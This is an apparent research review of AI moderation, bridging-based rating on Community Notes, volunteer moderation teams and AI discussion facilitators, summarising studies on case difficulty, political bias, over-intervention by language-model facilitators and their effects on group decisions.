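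People would find this test hard too. If two moderators disagree and the second prevails, the first would score zero on that case. A low score on cases where moderators disagreed therefore partly reflects the lack of a settled answer, which a better model can't fix. The undisputed cases are better evidence against the models, although a moderator, unlike the models, would normally have read the thread.

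#### Measuring how hard a case is

Alipour and colleagues also measured how much a comment's text helps a model predict the decision. The measure, pointwise V-information or PVI, compares the probability that a model gives to the actual decision after reading the text with the probability it would give without reading anything:

PVI = log₂ p(label given text) − log₂ p(label)

The label is the final decision, to approve or remove. Suppose moderators remove half of all comments, so the baseline probability of removal is 0.5. If a model reads a removed comment and puts the chance of removal at 0.8, the PVI is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.68 bits, because the text made the decision easier to predict. If the model puts the chance at 0.2, the PVI is about −1.32 bits, because the text made removal seem less likely. A wrong prediction lowers PVI more than an equally confident correct prediction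 raises it.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four-fifths of the cases, measured the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had measured every case. Disputes among humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at almost every level of difficulty. Cases in which a human overruled a bot had higher PVI, as one would expect if many were obvious keyword errors.

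In one of the hardest comments, the writer is glad that things are going back up and mentions buying during quiet moments at work. Moderators disagreed about the comment but eventually removed it. Its PVI was −2.41, which means RoBERTa estimated the chance of removal at only about 9%. Nothing in the wording explains the decision, so the reason was presumably in the thread, the author's history or a rule about the subject.

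The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough, because PVI measures how hard a case is for one model that sees only the comment. A current model given the thread and the earlier warnings might handle some of these cases easily, though probably not those in which two moderators read the same rule differently. The advice to send disputed cases to several moderators or an experienced one makes sense either way.

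### Scoring deliberative quality

AI can also score how well people argue without deciding what to remove. *AQuA* (2024) lists the five dimensions of the Discourse Quality Index as equality of participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect and constructive politics. A model can rate comments on these dimensions if it is given a description of each one or trained on comments that people have already coded. Researchers already rely on this kind of scoring. Li and colleagues, for example, had Gemma 4 score the discussions of people it had coached.

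The performance of automated measures varied strongly by type in *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality* (Kroon and Trilling, 2025), which reports results for more than 50 of them on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos. The measures ranged from word lists to language models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo).

Frey, Puschmann and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (October 2026), they reported that open-weight language models, which anyone can download, reliably recognised storytelling and emotion, even though people often signal these only indirectly. They applied the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost to 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were mostly civil, gave reasons and appealed to the common good. Other users were more often uncivil, but they also joked and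 responded to one another more.

A forum that ranked comments by their civility and the reasons they give would therefore tend to favour people with practice in public speaking. If it gave more weight to replies, it would favour people without that practice. Neither choice is neutral, so members should know which qualities raise a comment's score.

Scoring comments one at a time can also miss the best part of an argument. In the hypothetical thread about closing a street, the poster's concession that buses should be exempt is valuable mainly because it answers the critic's point about the hospital route, so a model needs both comments to judge it.

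### Political slant

An AI moderator could be accurate on average and still remove more acceptable comments from one side than from the other. None of these tests would reveal such a bias, because the researchers didn't compare a model's mistakes on left-wing comments with its mistakes on right-wing ones. Their results do suggest some ways it could arise.

A model can learn a bias from a community's past decisions. A system trained on r/politics in 2016 would have learned to associate the word "Russian" with removal, which could affect anyone defending a Russian position. Mazzoni and Failla warn that showing a model past decisions may also reproduce old biases. In VASTU, political subreddits were the easiest to predict, possibly because models learned which opinions each forum's members like. If a forum promoted comments on that basis, the best arguments for unpopular views would appear near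 the bottom of the page.

General training can also introduce a slant. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research that found toxicity classifiers gave disproportionate scores to text that mentioned identity groups or used dialect. In a thread about policing or immigration, such comments are unlikely to come equally from both sides. But it isn't obvious in advance which side the slant will favor. Alipour and colleagues cite work from 2021 on disproportionate removals among conservative, transgender and Black users, who are often on opposite sides of an argument.

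If a community's moderators are partisan, a model that copies them faithfully will reproduce their bias. In one disputed case, a rhyme accused a woman of murdering Seth Rich and promised that she would be hanged. Rich was a Democratic Party employee whose death in 2016 became the subject of conspiracy theories. The case involved a bot, and the final decision was to approve the rhyme. A model that followed this community's decisions would keep it up. Most forums would want it removed, and so would Reddit if it read the rhyme as a threat.

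The useful measure of a moderator's bias is the share of acceptable comments that each side loses. Counting each side's removals can't show bias, because one side may break the rules more often. If 10% of one side's comments break a rule and 5% of the other's do, a fair moderator removes the first side's comments at twice the rate. Researchers can estimate the share of acceptable comments lost by having people from both sides judge a sample of removals. They can also give the model pairs of comments that differ only in whom they attack. If the model removes "Only a fool would vote for this gun ban" but keeps "Only a fool would vote against this gun ban", the civility rule can't explain the difference.

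## Who decides: volunteer teams, votes and ratings across political sides

A biased moderator does less harm when other people share the decision. A forum can appoint a team of volunteers, let members vote on one another's comments, or favour content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree. These arrangements give power to different people, and each changes when an AI takes over part of the work.

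### Teams of volunteers

On Reddit, a moderator can remove any moderator with less seniority, so some disputes within a team are settled by seniority. Matias (2016) interviewed 14 moderators for *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, and one described a "coup attempt" by colleagues who removed other moderators for their political views. Someone noticed in time and reinstated the moderators who had been removed.

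Other teams try to include moderators who disagree with each other. The head moderator of one often quarrelsome subreddit advertised for an impartial moderator with no view on the organisation it discussed. Members objected that an outsider wouldn't know enough to do the job and argued for a balanced "3 party system" instead. The head moderator gave way, and the system was still in place more than a year later.

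Moderator teams recruit and train new members much as workplaces do. One popular subreddit received 600 applications in a single recruitment round and shortlisted 60 people for interviews. Some large subreddits take on beginners in groups, mentor them for several months, and give them more powers as they prove themselves.

Earlier researchers had described moderators as unpaid workers, civic leaders or oligarchs. Matias calls their work civic labour because they have to satisfy the company, their members and their fellow moderators at the same time. All three relationships mattered in July 2015, when moderators shut down more than 2,200 subreddits to protest Reddit's dismissal of an employee who had supported them. They wanted better software and more coordination with the company, and didn't ask for pay. Reddit conceded within hours. Some moderators had let their members vote on whether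 to join, while others lost their positions for joining without asking.

Many moderators reject the idea that they work for Reddit, but the company still benefits from their work. Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated in *All That’s Happening behind the Scenes*, using moderators' private logs, that volunteers worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth $3.4 million over the year at the usual rate for such work. *My other job*, a dissertation on moderation teams, argues that researchers should pay more attention to these economic relations.

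Members have little formal power over a moderation team, since only senior moderators and Reddit's staff can remove a moderator. But they can embarrass the team publicly if outsiders can examine the subreddit's records. When members of a large technology subreddit suspected its moderators of censoring political discussion, one member charted the subreddit's history and found that posts about surveillance had abruptly stopped. The moderators responsible left after press coverage and a sanction from Reddit.

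### Votes by members

Slashdot, a technology news site, relies on its readers for much of its moderation. Selected members receive a few points at a time, and each point moves a comment's score up or down by one. Readers choose the lowest score they want to see, so a low-scoring comment stays on the site but few people read it. Other members check whether the moderators used their points fairly.

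In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick found that thousands of users took part in Slashdot's moderation and that the community generally thought their decisions fair. However, the system was slow enough that much of a conversation could pass before the best and worst comments stood out. In *Crowdsourcing civility*, Lampe, Zube and colleagues (2014) used Slashdot's politics forum as a natural experiment, comparing it with the rest of the site. Users increasingly agreed about which comments deserved moderation, and the researchers conclude that distributed moderation makes civil discussion possible on a large scale. But the study compares topics rather than ways of moderating, so it can't show how the politics forum would have fared without the system.

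Agreement among voters is also a poor test of fairness when most are on the same side. Suppose 80 of a forum's 100 voters support a new gun law, and everyone upvotes the comments they agree with and downvotes the rest. Every comment in favour finishes at +60 and every comment against at −60, however good the arguments are. Reddit's communities recognised this problem early. Van Koevering and colleagues show that in 2010 the only visible rule on r/sports asked members not to downvote opinions they disagreed with.

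Slashdot's limited points and its checks on moderators probably reduce this effect. But an early low score can still hide a comment from people who might have raised it, a risk that Lampe and Resnick call premature negative consensus. Newcomers also learn from votes. Lampe and Johnston (2005), in *Follow the (Slash) Dot*, found that newcomers' behaviour depended on what they read and on the scores and replies they received, so someone who joins with an unpopular opinion may learn to keep it to themselves.

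### Ratings across political sides

Community Notes, on the social network X, also relies on votes but counts them differently. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it has a high bridging rating, which favours notes rated well by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, set out the formula:

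predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The program isn't given anyone's politics. It finds the numbers that best predict the ratings it has, so people who rate alike end up with similar positions. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and the note's positions have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs differ. The note's helpfulness, which X uses as its score, is the approval that leniency and shared views don't explain.

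Suppose 90% of raters are at position +1 and 10% are at −1. Everyone at +1 gives note A a rating of 1, and everyone at −1 gives it 0. Note B gets an average rating of 0.7 from each side.

| | Rating from +1 | Rating from −1 | Plain average | Note's position | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

For note A, a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0.5 reproduce both ratings, because 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. Note A has the higher plain average, but note B has the higher bridging score. Twitter (now X) had earlier selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Note A would have passed that test with the larger side's votes alone.

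The example sets the overall mean and everyone's leniency to zero, puts every rater at one of two positions, and assumes that the formula fits perfectly. The real program estimates everything at once, and most people rate only a few notes, so it penalises large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on helpfulness was five times the penalty on positions. This makes the program attribute approval to shared views wherever possible. A note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear, but that threshold doesn't apply to the numbers in the table because the real scores are measured relative to the overall mean.

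The program also places everyone on a single line. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that this line need not run from the political left to the right. On a forum about a bus lane, it might separate drivers from cyclists. A forum with several unrelated divisions would need more than one line. However, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X has kept to one "to avoid overfitting", meaning that a more complicated model might fit chance patterns in the data.

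#### What the notes achieve and how many never appear

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed users about misleading posts and showed some of them the notes as well. In the survey they used to choose an algorithm, notes selected by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Choosing the best performer tends to overstate its effect, and in the next survey the figure for bridging was 26%. More people also found the notes selected by bridging helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

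Most notes never reach the public, and many get too few ratings to have a real chance. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that only 9.0% of human-written notes in data from the first months of 2026 earned the "helpful" status needed to appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for success. Some of these notes might have appealed to both political sides if more people had rated them.

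Bridging also gives people a reason to cheat, since a group could fake agreement by having its members pretend to hold opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, including looking for cliques that rate the same notes and waiting for more ratings before a note's provisional success becomes final.

Even honest raters can reject a true note because one side dislikes it. Bridging is therefore better suited to choosing which comments a discussion forum puts at the top than which it removes. A comment that half the members hate may follow every rule and contain the objection they most need to answer.

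### Mixed teams on Wikipedia

Unlike raters on Community Notes, who never have to talk to each other, Wikipedia's editors have to agree on a text. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's leaning from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism or liberalism. An algorithm predicted each article's quality grade, and articles whose editors were more widely spread across the political range had higher grades, especially when the subject was politics.

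For political articles, a one-unit increase in the spread multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19. A full unit is the difference between a team that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes, and the spread among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the analysis used the same scale, an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%. The estimates of political leaning were also rough. Their correlation with the party that 28 American editors said they supported was only 0.35.

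On article discussion pages, mixed teams argued more but with less hostility, and about fewer topics. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, particularly the one requiring a neutral point of view. One editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality but admitted it had left the article "in a better state".

Several conditions seem to have helped:

- The sides were fairly balanced. Lone editors who took on a like-minded group had more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans.
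- Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so editors couldn't go off and write their own version.
- Editors could appeal to policies that applied to everyone.
- Administrators could undo edits, lock pages or ban people when discussion failed.

Editors chose which articles to work on, so people who join mixed teams may be better at handling disagreement. But the finding has some support from *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias that treats political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength. A forum could reasonably try a politically mixed moderation team on this evidence, but it would have to supply the other conditions too. That would be difficult on Reddit, where anyone who loses an argument over how to run a subreddit can start another.

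### When AI writes and people judge

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes. X accepted its first AI note writer that September.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher. All the raters could see that an AI had written the notes, so the study can't separate their reaction to the label from their opinion of the text.

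X showed 13% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness.

AI writing has since grown quickly. Miller and colleagues, who belong to the Community Notes team, report that a single AI writer run by that team produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September, Community Notes was showing 86% more notes per day than before AI writers were introduced. People remained important, since 30% of the posts with a successful note in June had no AI proposal.

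People still decide which notes X shows, but software determines much of what they get to rate. The AI writer drafts several notes, and other models, some of them trained on past ratings, discard drafts that seem likely to fail. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks it every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings. This saves time for volunteers, who already leave many notes unrated. But it also means a few early ratings can get a note deleted that later raters might have liked, much as an early low score can bury a comment on Slashdot. Training on past ratings also favors notes that sound acceptable to both sides, even though they may be wrong.

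X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Its model, Grok, drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of these notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone. Few people rated the joint notes, and only about 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

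Grok also adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Leaving out value judgements is sensible when writing a factual note, but it would be a bad way to revise a forum's rules, because deciding how much rudeness to tolerate in exchange for frank argument is a value judgement.

### What volunteers could lose

The loss of expertise that Neumann and colleagues expect would also affect a forum's rules. When volunteers apply a rule, they learn where it fails, argue about the awkward cases and rewrite it. If a model applies the rule, the people who write it lose that experience. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that members can't evade it, but then members couldn't challenge its wording. The researchers conclude that AI should only assist people or supplement their deliberation, because it can't take responsibility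 for a decision.

The concern about expertise applies to volunteer teams because new moderators earn greater powers by showing that they can be trusted with smaller ones. If an AI handles all the easy removals, beginners have less to practise on, and after a few years the team may have nobody ready for the hard cases.

The counterargument is that volunteers are overworked and that much of their work does not improve their judgement. One moderator told Matias that the job was "janitorial", and gave the example of removing hundreds of racist comments telling people to kill themselves. An AI that removed such comments would leave moderators more time for training newcomers and for the small share of comments they disagree about.

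This is a good argument for automating the obvious cases, provided that the time saved goes to the hard ones. That may not happen if the AI also creates new work. On Community Notes, AI made notes easier to write, but people still need to rate every extra note. A team could protect its skills by judging a random sample of comments before seeing the AI's verdicts. Beginners could start with this sample. Repeated disagreement with the AI would show moderators which rule to rewrite.

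### One model for many forums

Even forums with expert moderators could grow more alike if they all used the same model. Rules were already spreading between subreddits before language models could have had much influence, as Van Koevering and colleagues show. Subreddits were more likely to adopt some rules, such as a ban on off-topic posts, if they shared a moderator with a community that already had them. Subreddits on similar topics also copied each other's basic rules. Subreddits didn't simply imitate the largest communities, and those with many members in common were, if anything, less likely to adopt the same rules.

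Decisions by Reddit itself affected many communities at once. After the company redesigned the site in May 2018, subreddits adopted broad sets of rules much faster. After it closed many hateful communities in June 2020, they copied one another's rules on hate speech and harassment less often, perhaps because Reddit was now enforcing such rules itself. The researchers warn that mandates from above could remove useful variety and discourage communities from inventing rules for new problems. (They infer these influences from the timing of changes, without having observed moderators' discussions.)

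A shared AI moderator could have a similar effect without anyone issuing a mandate. Two forums might write different rules against hostility and still treat a sarcastic comment the same way, because the same model is used to apply both sets of rules. The model would also repeat its mistakes across forums. At present, someone whose comment one team wrongly removes can often post it in another forum, where different people will judge it.

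In each year from 2011 to 2013, 37–51% of the subreddits that first appeared in the archive had hardly any rules. Later ones increasingly started with a ready-made set, so AI would not be starting this trend. Mazzoni and Failla found that past moderation decisions can help a shared model follow local standards in large subreddits. But new communities have no past decisions to give the model, so they depend most on its general standards for acceptable behaviour.

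To test whether an AI moderator follows local standards, Reddit could ask moderators from many subreddits whether they would allow each of a few hundred borderline comments. The AI would then judge the same comments under each subreddit's rules. If its verdicts varied much less between subreddits than the moderators' did, it would be replacing local standards with its own.

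## AI that facilitates a discussion while it runs

During a discussion, facilitators try to get quiet members to speak and to bring out why someone objects to a plan. Moderators can't do either just by removing hostile comments.

Suppose a shopkeeper writes in a thread about a bus lane, "Anyone who supports this has never had to earn a living." A facilitator would leave the comment up, but could reframe the attack as a worry about losing trade and ask whether the problem is deliveries or customers who park outside. They could also invite a reply from a bus passenger who hasn't commented since the first day. If the thread drifts to the mayor's expenses, they could bring it back to the lane.

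### Human facilitators in online rulemaking

US government agencies usually have to let the public comment on a regulation before they adopt it, but ordinary people seldom comment. RegulationRoom, an experimental site run by Cornell University, tried to change this by adding human facilitators to online discussions of proposed rules. Part of the facilitators' job was to give newcomers the information they needed to join in (Park, Cardie and colleagues, 2012, *Facilitative Moderation for Online Participation in eRulemaking*).

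In *The Magic Sauce*, Epstein and Leshed (2016) interviewed the facilitators and found that they mainly managed the stream of comments and responded to comments and commenters. Both tasks were meant to get useful input on the regulation at hand. The researchers warn that this goal can crowd out the slower one of teaching people how to take part in the next consultation without help.

*Behind the Interface: Human Moderation for Deliberative Engagement* reports that the RegulationRoom moderator was pivotal in keeping discussion active within and between groups of commenters. It does not establish which techniques encouraged people to talk across groups or how those techniques affected the quality of comments. Developers who want an AI to copy a good facilitator therefore have a list of techniques but little evidence about which ones work.

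### The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

Stanford University's platform automates the procedural part of a facilitator's job. It was built for Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample of the public receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. Under strict guidelines, in-person facilitators may not give opinions, correct false statements or push for consensus, and they should intervene as little as possible. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* how they turned these guidelines into software.

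Between 8 and 15 people meet in a video room. After instructions and introductions, they work through an agenda that the organisers have already checked, which lists arguments for and against each proposal. The software follows fixed rules, although organisers can change some settings.

| What happens in the room | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Someone asks to speak | Gives them 45 seconds, or a place in a queue that everyone can see |
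| Someone needs to interrupt | Gives them 15 seconds and stops the speaker's clock |
| Nobody speaks for 20 seconds | Prompts everyone to contribute |
| One person says nothing for about three minutes | Prompts that person privately |
| Someone clicks "Move On" | Polls the room privately, and moves on if most of those who answer, and at least two people, agree |
| The group reaches 90% and then 100% of the time for a topic | Asks whether it has covered all the arguments |
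| The group reaches 120% | Moves on without a vote, after those in the queue have spoken |

The last topic runs for its full allotted time so that every room finishes together. Many events then add 15 minutes for participants to write, rank and edit questions for a panel of experts.

Some of the private prompts mention whichever argument on the agenda the group has discussed least. If a group has spent ten minutes on the cost of nuclear power and none on its waste, the platform might privately ask a quiet participant what they think about the waste. A human facilitator in a meeting room would have to call on that person in front of everyone. AI tracks which arguments have come up, but people wrote and checked the arguments.

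AI also helps with moderation by scoring the live transcript for toxicity. When a remark scores too high, the software polls the participants who weren't involved and passes the result to human supervisors, who decide whether to mute or block someone.

The platform has no moderator persona to chair the conversation or comment on what people have said. Gelauff and colleagues wanted participants to talk to one another and to feel that the discussion was theirs. They also preferred a visible queue to a weighted one that would have divided speaking time slightly more equally but less transparently. This seems sensible for a divided group, since people who lose a turn to a hidden formula may well suspect that it favours the other side.

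More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in the metaverse. Other groups have discussed immigration, abortion access and nuclear power.

The best test of whether such a system can replace a human moderator comes from Finland. Researchers randomly assigned participants to meet with a human moderator, either face to face or by ordinary video call, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. The 266 participants in the platform groups met in November 2023 and discussed two contentious topics, drug policy and taxes on fuel and motoring. According to Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, the finding mostly held in a later audio-only trial in Nepal.

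However, similar opinion shifts don't prove that the discussions were equally good. A shy participant may have said less in one format than another without changing the average shift. Briefing material can also change opinions, and if everyone reads the same material, the way a group is run may make little difference to the result. The trial is good evidence that a well-prepared discussion doesn't need a human facilitator, but weaker evidence about discussions that nobody has prepared.

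### AI facilitators that write their own messages

A language model can do more than a timer and a set of prepared prompts because it can respond to what people say, but it also tends to say a lot. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI facilitator with participants given the same role. The human facilitators sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, while the AI sent seven of about 79 words, so it wrote roughly seven times as much.

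The AI also addressed particular members more often, doing so in 68% of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Of the human facilitators, 23% never did so. Groups with the AI shared more facts, but Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* that sharing more facts did not reliably lead to better decisions. They then designed a facilitator to fix this.

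#### A task with a correct answer

Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member saw six facts about every candidate, four that everyone had and two that only that member had. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own facts pointed to a different person. A group could find the right answer only by combining its members' private facts.

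The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, didn't have the ratings or the answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Some groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody, some had a private one for each member, and the rest had none. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 in each of the two AI conditions (56.5%).

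This is a large gain, but its size is uncertain because there were only 46 groups per condition. Part of it may come from groups agreeing more often, since a group counted as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with either kind of AI. The shared facilitator led groups to disclose more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 against 1.7. The private facilitators had no clear effect on disclosure, yet their groups did just as well.

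A hiring panel is better off when it agrees on the right person. No hidden fact would settle an argument about abortion, though, and a facilitator that makes unanimity more likely could leave real disagreement unspoken.

#### A task without one

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, used a task with no correct answer. In two studies with 879 participants, groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. Each group did this three times, with three charities and a five-minute text chat each time. Members gave their preferred split before and after each chat, and the researchers measured how much closer together the splits had moved.

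The first study compared facilitators based on three models. The second, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for specific problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and no facilitator. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having it.

Participants often explained that the AI had included everyone, but the transcripts don't support this. Members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages when an AI was present. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per chat, compared with 128 for the three people combined. Participants' ratings after each chat showed no gain either, with feeling heard averaging 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. Being mentioned in a summary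 may feel like inclusion in hindsight without giving anyone more say.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one, than when people talked without a facilitator. The drop was statistically strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and were likely to find some difference among nine charities.

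Parisi and colleagues think repetition caused the effect. Suppose two members want to give a charity a third of the money and one wants to give it a tenth. If the AI lists all three figures in a summary, the tenth starts to look like a position the group should compromise with. Nobody instructed the AI to favour a charity, and the overall measure of consensus showed nothing unusual. A forum would miss such an effect if it checked only whether members liked its facilitator or agreed with each other more.

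The lack of a gain in consensus is only weak evidence that the AI can't help groups agree. The typical group scored 100 out of 100 for agreement after talking, which left almost no room for improvement. Participants also knew that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the donations. Many who preferred to do without the AI said their group already agreed.

#### Finding common ground or adding a missing view

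In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues chose two policies that divide the Dutch public: making homeowners improve their houses' energy performance, and building more wind farms in the North Sea. Groups of four chatted for 15 minutes, pausing every two and a half minutes for a message from an AI. Each group discussed one policy with each of two AIs.

One AI summarised what members had in common and suggested a compromise. The other looked for an opinion that nobody in the group had expressed. It drew on profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, introduced the kind of person who holds the missing opinion, and gave evidence for it.

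With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups ended up further in the direction they had already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. With the AI that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also thought this AI was better at bringing in new arguments, but it didn't increase their respect or empathy for people who disagreed.

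There is good reason to expect this pattern, because if three people in a group of four oppose wind farms, the group's common ground is mostly opposition to wind farms, and a summary of it shows the fourth member how outnumbered they are. But the study had only 16 participants, all master's students, and no groups without AI. One or two people changing their minds could produce the difference, and the researchers call the results descriptive. The study is a reason to test the idea properly, but it isn't enough evidence for a forum to choose one AI over the other.

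Of the three tasks, only the Dutch one was contentious. In the hiring task, people disagreed because they had different facts, and they agreed once they shared them. In the charity task, participants mostly agreed. The strongest positive result therefore comes from a kind of disagreement that is rare in politics, and the only trial on a divisive subject is very small. None of these trials shows that an AI facilitator can improve an angry argument between people who want different things.

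### When an AI should stay silent

Facilitators also have to decide when to say nothing. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave ten researchers in computational social science hundreds of six-comment discussion excerpts, some from Cornell's rulemaking site, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the researchers usually said no. Six open-weight language models chose to intervene much more often, and many of their interventions were meant to offer encouragement.

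In 36 excerpts, none of the people agreed with the majority of the models. The researchers examined the five most extreme cases and found that participants were describing their experiences rather than arguing. In one, they were sharing stories about work, education and changing gender roles. People who describe a personal experience, such as losing a job, probably don't need an AI facilitator to thank them for their perspective.

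The experts also disagreed with each other about when to intervene. In an exchange about injustice in the First World War, half wanted to encourage the polite start and half wanted to calm the later part. There may be no single right moment to intervene that a model could learn.

Tsirmpas and colleagues also had the models predict whether the real facilitator of a discussion had spoken next. Some models almost always predicted that the facilitator had, and others almost never did. The researchers conclude that, for people and models alike, it is easier to recognise when to stay silent than when to step in. Their figures support this only weakly for models. Facilitators spoke next in about a third of the cases, so a program that never intervened would have an F1 score of about 0.80 for recognising when to stay silent, and none of the models averaged that high. ModernBERT, the small trained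 model that did well at predicting which comments communities value, was more consistent than the language models, and developers can adjust how readily it intervenes.

The models in this test had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading systems are now much larger and more capable, and they might time their messages better, especially if they could read the whole thread. But training a model to be helpful in a one-to-one chat, where it is supposed to answer every message, prepares it poorly for a group discussion in which it should usually stay quiet.

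Developers can build in restraint. Córdova and colleagues' system worked in these steps:

1. The software checks the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. When it finds one, a language model scores each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be.
3. If no score is above 70, the facilitator stays silent.
4. If one is, a language model writes the message.
5. If someone has posted in the meantime, the software discards the message and starts again.

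The last step matters because people often solve the problem themselves. If the quiet member speaks up, or someone else asks for the reason, a facilitator that asks a few seconds later only interrupts the discussion.

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a research project with the social scientists Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, sets different limits on its AI in an experiment that is still under way. The experiment pairs people who disagree, and the AI steps in when it detects, for example, frustration, an unsupported claim, or both people restating their views without answering each other. The AI must then wait for at least eight more messages from the participants before speaking again, and it can speak only a few times in a session. A second AI invites a participant to say more if they have written less than about half as much as their partner.

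This system also treats a rebuttal as a reason to intervene. That would be far too sensitive for ChangeMyView, where nearly every top-level reply is a rebuttal, so the waiting period would have to prevent most of the unnecessary interventions. A better trigger there might be a rebuttal that nobody answers. Two members who are rude but still responding to each other's points don't need a facilitator, though a civility rule may require a moderator to step in.

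What the AI says matters as well as when it says it. In an earlier part of the project, people read heated conversations written by language models, each followed by a facilitator's message. They preferred messages that acknowledged someone's feelings, connected the two sides or encouraged people to see the other point of view. They least liked reminders of what others do or what the community expects. This fits with the six-subreddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, in which civility reminders had no detectable benefit, though the people in this study were only judging messages in conversations they weren't part of. Acknowledging feelings can also go wrong in public. If someone has just called refugees parasites and the reply begins by recognising that person's frustration, a refugee in the thread may think the forum is taking sides.

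It is also unclear whether the AI's messages should be public. Members of the hiring groups rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on all eight questions, and clearly higher on seven. Some complained that the AI told each person something different. But Stanford's private prompts are a considerate way to encourage a shy person. A reasonable compromise would be to send invitations privately, using wording that anyone can look up, and to post anything about the substance of the argument publicly.

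### Who stays away

People in these trials had already agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the earlier decision about whether to join. In February 2025, they showed 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to represent the adult population, descriptions of tasks in organised political discussions, such as summarising contributions or detecting disruption. Each person read that AI would do three randomly chosen tasks and humans would do three others. The researchers then asked how interested they would be in joining.

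They were less interested in joining when AI did the task, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the discussion to be worse, by about 0.22. Both effects were small on average but varied between people. The most put off were people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI, had little experience of using it, or didn't think of it as having human qualities such as a sense of humour. Perceived risk made about twice as much difference as perceived benefit. People with a favourable view of AI were about as willing to join either kind of discussion, and sometimes preferred the one with AI.

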